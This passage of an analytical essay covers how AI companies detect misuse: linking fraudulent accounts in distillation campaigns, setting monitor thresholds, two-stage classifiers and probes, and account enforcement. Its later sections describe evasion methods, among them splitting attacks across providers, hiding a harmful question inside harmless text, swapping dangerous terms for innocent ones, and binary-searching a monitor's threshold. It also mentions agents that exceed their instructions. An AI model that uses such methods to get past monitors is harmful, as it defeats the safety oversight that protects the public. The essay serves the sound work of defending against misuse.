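Accounts can also share traces unrelated to what their users write. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese companies exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In DeepSeek's campaign, groups of accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. The content was evidence too, because a request for careful data analysis is harmless on its own but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

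One shared identifier is weaker evidence that two accounts are linked than it seems, because the number of pairs of accounts grows with the square of the number of accounts. Suppose a service has a million accounts and an attacker runs 100 of them. There are about 500 billion pairs, and the attacker runs both accounts in only 4,950. If half of the attacker's pairs match on an identifier, but only one in 10,000 of the other pairs does, then about 2,475 of the matches are the attacker's and about 50 million are not.

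| Independent identifiers that must match | False links | Real links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 2,475 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1,238 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 619 |

Linking accounts that share one identifier produces about 20,000 false links for each real one. Requiring three shared identifiers removes nearly all the false links and still leaves plenty of real ones. This calculation assumes that the identifiers match independently, which isn't true of students at one university, who may share an internet address, a timetable and an assignment. An operator who starts from an account already known to be bad has only a million pairs to check, instead of 500 billion.

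Links also form chains. If account A shares an address with B, and B shares a payment card with C, an operator may put all three in one group. A single false link can therefore merge two large groups. Requiring more than one kind of evidence for each link makes this less likely. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that use this approach to find fake social media accounts. They combine an embedding of each user's text with a map of who is connected to whom, and look for groups of accounts that are close in both.

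Investigators can also use traces on other websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes X accounts from one suspicious group reposting content that a ChatGPT account from another group had generated. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same post within a few hours of each other, and all the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably part of one operation. This kind of evidence can be convincing, but it usually appears only after the model has generated the content.

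Each identifier also joins some innocent people, and the operator has to collect personal information to use it.

| Identifier | Innocent people who may share it | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Households, universities, customers of one VPN | Rough location and hours of activity |
| Payment method | Families, employees of one company | Legal identity |
| Timing of requests | Users of the same scheduling software | Daily routine |
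| Similar content | People in the same job or class | What users ask about |
| Activity on other sites | People who follow the same news | A connection between private chats and public posts |

Even when accounts are correctly linked, one person may not be responsible for all their activity. Anthropic found a single reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, used two pools of accounts, and some accounts in the second also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Treating each pool as one attacker's work would have attributed these competitors' traffic to Alibaba. Grouping accounts by pool therefore works well for identifying fraudulent accounts but poorly for judging what somebody is trying to achieve.

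Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, and that it may ask users to prove their identity. It needs these measures because single bans achieve little. When it banned the first of Alibaba's pools, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. After it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the operator returned within days.

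That platform also shows how privacy and linking conflict. It reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which means nobody keeps the text after the model answers. Companies buy such services to protect trade secrets or patients' records, but without the text an operator can't compare today's request with last month's. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology help requires some data retention and evidence about who the user is. An operator could limit the loss of privacy by keeping text only on high-risk subjects and only briefly, but the requests in a slow campaign would then be harder to link.

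These reports describe successes. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it stopped an attempt, begun in early July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company linked more than 15,000 accounts to the attempt, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). It is unclear from that total how many accounts the company missed or linked wrongly. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic's September report also gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects.

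### Splitting the work between companies

An attacker can avoid all these links by sending the pieces to different AI companies. Suppose the attacker splits the 40-item campaign from the first table evenly among four companies. Even a company that groups its ten items perfectly finds a sum only 3.2 standard deviations above normal, compared with 6.3 for all 40. If it checks 10,000 groups of users, about seven harmless groups will look at least that suspicious by chance.

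OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an earlier report with the same title as the one on the X accounts, notes that attackers increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. In Anthropic's cases, each model often had a separate role. A network of fake dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, another company's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and a third to make profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Zhipu, another Chinese company, had one American company's model solve hacking challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the answers.

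The virologists' platform divided its requests by how likely Claude was to refuse them. It sent the sensitive ones to a more permissive model, and before each release its developers tested that those requests never reached Claude. Claude's refusals, though good in themselves, thus kept the most suspicious requests out of Anthropic's logs, where they would have helped to show what the more innocent ones were for.

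Companies can recover some of this evidence by sharing it. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In some of the distillation cases, partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped confirm who was responsible. Anthropic also passed its findings about the dating apps to the companies whose models had filled the other roles.

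An indicator such as an internet address lets another company search its own logs, but only after somebody has noticed the attack, and it stops being useful once the attacker changes address. It also doesn't let anybody read the pieces of the attack together. Companies that wanted to run something like the stateful monitor across their services would have to send their rivals the text or embeddings of their users' conversations, which would reduce privacy far more than anything one company does alone. No agreement between companies would cover the pieces that an attacker gives to an open model on a private computer.

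## Thresholds, second checks and what a flag triggers

After choosing an aggregation rule, an operator still has to decide how suspicious a unit must be to be flagged and what a flag triggers. These decisions depend on each other. A rule that raises far too many false alarms to be used for closing accounts may still be quite good at selecting conversations for a second check.

### Starting from the number of tolerable mistakes

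Suppose a service handles a million conversations a month and its reviewers can deal with 1,000 false alarms. The operator can then afford a false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation, and can work backwards from there to the item threshold:

1. Run the monitor over a large sample of complete harmless conversations without stopping any of them.
2. For each conversation, record the score that settles the outcome. Under the any rule this is the highest score, and under a rule that requires three flags it is the third highest.
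3. Choose the item threshold that 0.1% of these recorded scores reach. With 20,000 conversations, that means about 20 of them.
4. Check the resulting rate on a second sample.

The operator doesn't have to assume that errors are independent, because the recorded scores already reflect any clustering. The operator also doesn't need to know how common misuse is, which is partly why Pramod and colleagues set their budget on harmless runs.

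The first step matters because when a live monitor ends the conversations it flags, the log stops at the first flag, so the operator can't tell how many of them would later have crossed a higher threshold. The fourth step guards against choosing a threshold that happens to suit one sample. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, for example, monitors were worse on average at timing their flags on split-up attacks when thresholds were fixed in advance.

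Real traffic isn't labelled as harmless, but only the highest-scoring conversations affect the threshold, so a person can read the top 50 or so and remove the real attacks. Removing everything that another monitor flags would be a mistake, because that would also remove many false alarms.

An operator who instead tunes on single turns and accepts false flags on 0.1% of them can get false alarms on up to 2% of twenty-turn conversations. That is 20,000 a month if every conversation has twenty turns. Tuning on whole conversations also fails if they are all short. Suppose the operator reaches 0.1% on five-turn conversations, but a tenth of the live ones have 100 turns. With independent errors, the any rule flags 2% of the long ones. The overall rate is then 0.29%, almost three times the budget, and more than two thirds of the false alarms interrupt long conversations. The threshold that flagged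 every harmless ShareGPT chat was an extreme case of this. OpenAI warns that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, may wrongly interrupt long-running agent tasks. It doesn't give the cause, but a monitor has more chances to make a mistake in a long run.

### How likely harm must be before acting

A budget limits the number of false alarms, but it doesn't show whether an action is worth taking. For that, let $p$ be the probability that a unit is harmful, $C_{fp}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{fn}$ the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$, and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{fn}$. Acting is therefore better when

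$$p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp} + C_{fn}}.$$

The table applies this to three actions. The costs are invented, with one wrongly refused reply as the unit.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when harm is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a second check | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Refuse one reply | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Close the account | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A second check costs a little computing and perhaps a short delay. Closing an account can cut somebody off from months of work.

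Take again the attack with twenty disguised pieces, where the monitor flags 10% of the pieces and 1% of harmless turns, and one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. If flags are independent, the number of flags in twenty turns gives these probabilities:

| Flags | Probability of an attack | Strongest action justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016% | Second check |
| 2 | 0.18% | Second check |
| 3 | 1.9% | Refuse one reply |
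| 4 | 18% | Refuse one reply |
| 5 | 71% | Refuse one reply |
| 6 | 96% | Close the account |

The any rule acts on the first flag, so it is suitable only for triggering a second check. Among a million conversations, it flags about 182,000 harmless ones and catches 88 of the 100 attacks. Sending every flagged conversation to a second check costs about 1,800 units and could prevent up to 8,800 units of harm. Closing 182,000 accounts instead would cost 164 million units to prevent the same harm.

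If the monitor's mistakes fall mostly on specialists, as in the earlier example, even six flags leave the odds of an attack at about 1 to 6,000. An operator who closed accounts after six flags would almost always ban a chemist rather than an attacker. Before closing an account, the operator needs evidence from a source that doesn't share the monitor's mistakes, such as a person who reads the flagged turns.

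The weight given to a miss should also reflect only the harm that the action would prevent. If the service already refuses most harmful requests, closing the account prevents only the harm from the rest. Lowering the weight of a miss from 100 to 10 raises the threshold for closing the account from 90% to about 99%.

Few operators can quantify how bad a miss or a false alarm is, but any threshold they choose implies a ratio between the two. If 1 in 1,000 of the least suspicious replies that an operator refuses is harmful, the operator is treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Judging whether that ratio is reasonable is often easier than estimating the two values from scratch.

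A milder action justifies a lower threshold. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. OpenAI let people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model to soften the effect on honest users. Anthropic's biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 similarly pass some questions to the older Opus 4.8. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. A user whose harmless question is passed on gets a weaker answer rather than none. The method protects against misuse only if the weaker model can't give the same harmful help.

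### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

In a two-stage check, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and sends whatever looks even slightly suspicious to a stronger monitor. The system acts only if the stronger monitor also raises a flag. This combines two of the counting rules by applying an any rule over the items in the first stage and an all rule over the two monitors.

Suppose the first stage uses the "any" rule from the example, and the second is a monitor that reads the whole conversation, catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless conversations. How well they work together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. In the last row of the table, the second monitor raises false alarms only on conversations that the first also flagged, and it catches every attack that the first caught.

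| Monitors | Harmless conversations flagged | Attacks caught | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alone | 18.2% | 88% | about 2,070 |
| Second alone | 1% | 90% | about 110 |
| Both, independent errors | 0.18% | 79% | about 23 |
| Both, shared errors | 1% | 88% | about 114 |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, the pair raises less than a fifth as many false alarms as the second monitor alone but misses about twice as many attacks. If the errors are shared, the pair performs almost the same as the second monitor alone, but the second monitor reads only 18% of the conversations. That saving may still be the main reason to use two stages.

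The system can't catch an attack that the first stage doesn't pass on, so the operator should set the first threshold based on recall and use the second to control false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues did this in an early version of Anthropic's system. They set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and the second to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. The first was about a third as expensive to run, but it processed all the traffic, so it accounted for 77% of the cost.

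Requiring both monitors to agree has a drawback when somebody is trying to evade them, because fooling either one is enough.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers exploited this separation. Some scattered a harmful question through a long harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so that the answer made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

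This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they moved to two stages and then replaced the first classifier with a probe that reuses activations the model has already computed. For an open 27-billion-parameter model, the paper estimates that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate small classifier.

In the final version, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchanges that the probe escalates, and the system combines the two scores:

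$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

This is looser than requiring both to agree, since a very high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score. An attacker who fools only the classifier may still be caught, but fooling the probe is still enough to evade detection.

The training also accounts for how the system will use the scores. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token, and one flag blocks the rest of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe then gets a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange, but not for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

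The next table compares the four versions. A serious break is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute compared with the previous system | Serious breaks found | Queries refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
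| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that monitoring now adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The evidence on robustness is weaker because serious breaks were so rare. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Testers also worked under different bounty schemes and on different guarded models. Nobody found an attack on the final version that drew out detailed answers to all eight questions.

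The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the previous generation, but the comparable figure for that system in the table is 0.073%. The final version refused slightly more queries than the two versions before it. These rates are per query and include any correct refusals. If every conversation had twenty queries and refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 1% of conversations.

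### What companies disclose about enforcement

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes checks at several levels. In each conversation, fast classifiers look for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity content and send anything they flag to a "safety reasoner". This second model decides which kind of threat the response belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. For higher-risk uses, a classifier that reads activations can pause the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether it should continue. A false alarm from the classifier therefore only delays the text if the second check clears it.

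A different monitor looks for agents that exceed their instructions. It runs alongside the agent and can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. Some requests from outside software arrive without a conversation identifier. OpenAI monitors these one by one, but it can't connect them into a complete run or pause the conversation automatically.

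Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent and for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. It can then respond in several ways:

- monitor the account more closely or block more of its requests
- ask the user to apply for a trusted access programme
- restrict access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities
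- suspend or ban the account.

A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can send an identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", and one result in the card shows how much the safeguards can hinder defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a demonstration exploit, which security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real. With trusted access, it completed 92%. Vetting users makes sense under the cost rule because vetted defenders are less likely to misuse the model and refusing them does more damage. Anthropic also gives vetted users separate access. It says Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use, and only vetted partners get Mythos.

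OpenAI says its public description of these safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. It doesn't publish the account thresholds or explain how flags from several conversations count toward them. It also doesn't say how many accounts it reviews, restricts or bans, or how many of those decisions it reverses. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on deliberately difficult examples, so the results can't show how often the monitor stops ordinary users. Keeping the thresholds secret is easy to justify, but publishing the share of reviewed accounts that turned out to be harmless would help attackers much less.

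### What a refusal teaches an attacker

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from mildest to bluntest, and wants the bluntest one that gets through. If the monitor is consistent, the attacker can try the middle version, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat, finding the threshold in at most ten tries.

The search also leaves evidence, since about half of the ten tries end in a refusal. An operator who reviews accounts after three flags would usually notice, unless the attacker spreads the tries over several accounts. Even then, the versions resemble one another, and Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks through this kind of similarity. A stricter threshold for suspicious accounts, like OpenAI's, might also help, because the threshold would then change during the search and the attacker's later results would no longer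 show what would get through from a new account.

More detailed feedback makes the search easier. OpenAI let outside testers see what each stage of its safeguards had blocked, and it reports that this helped them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have, although the four testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. An ordinary refusal should therefore not reveal which stage fired or which message caused it. A visible pause in the text could also suggest that the first stage fired, even if the second then cleared the answer.

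An operator can hide why it refused a request, but the attacker will still notice the refusal. The operator can instead let the answer through, record the flag, and act against the account later. The attacker then gets the answer but can't tell which request caused the ban.

Whether delayed enforcement is acceptable depends on how the harm happens. An agent that sends out stolen data does the damage in one step, and a ban the next day doesn't recover the data. For known biological threats, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer. Delayed enforcement can still prevent that kind of harm if it comes before the last step and the attacker can't continue from a new account.

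Many operators could reasonably refuse a clearly harmful reply at once with a short, general message, while keeping the account's flag count hidden. However, honest users then can't correct a misunderstanding, because nobody explains it to them. Operators can respond differently when the monitor flags the agent rather than the user. In some products, OpenAI shows the user why it paused an agent and lets the user decide whether it is safe to continue.

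A company can also weaken an answer without telling the user. Anthropic planned this for a Claude Fable 5 safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people develop advanced AI models. According to a passage of the original system card quoted by a reader on Hacker News, users would not see this safeguard, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic soon changed it to pass such requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker less to learn from, but a researcher affected by mistake may spend days looking for the fault in their own code.
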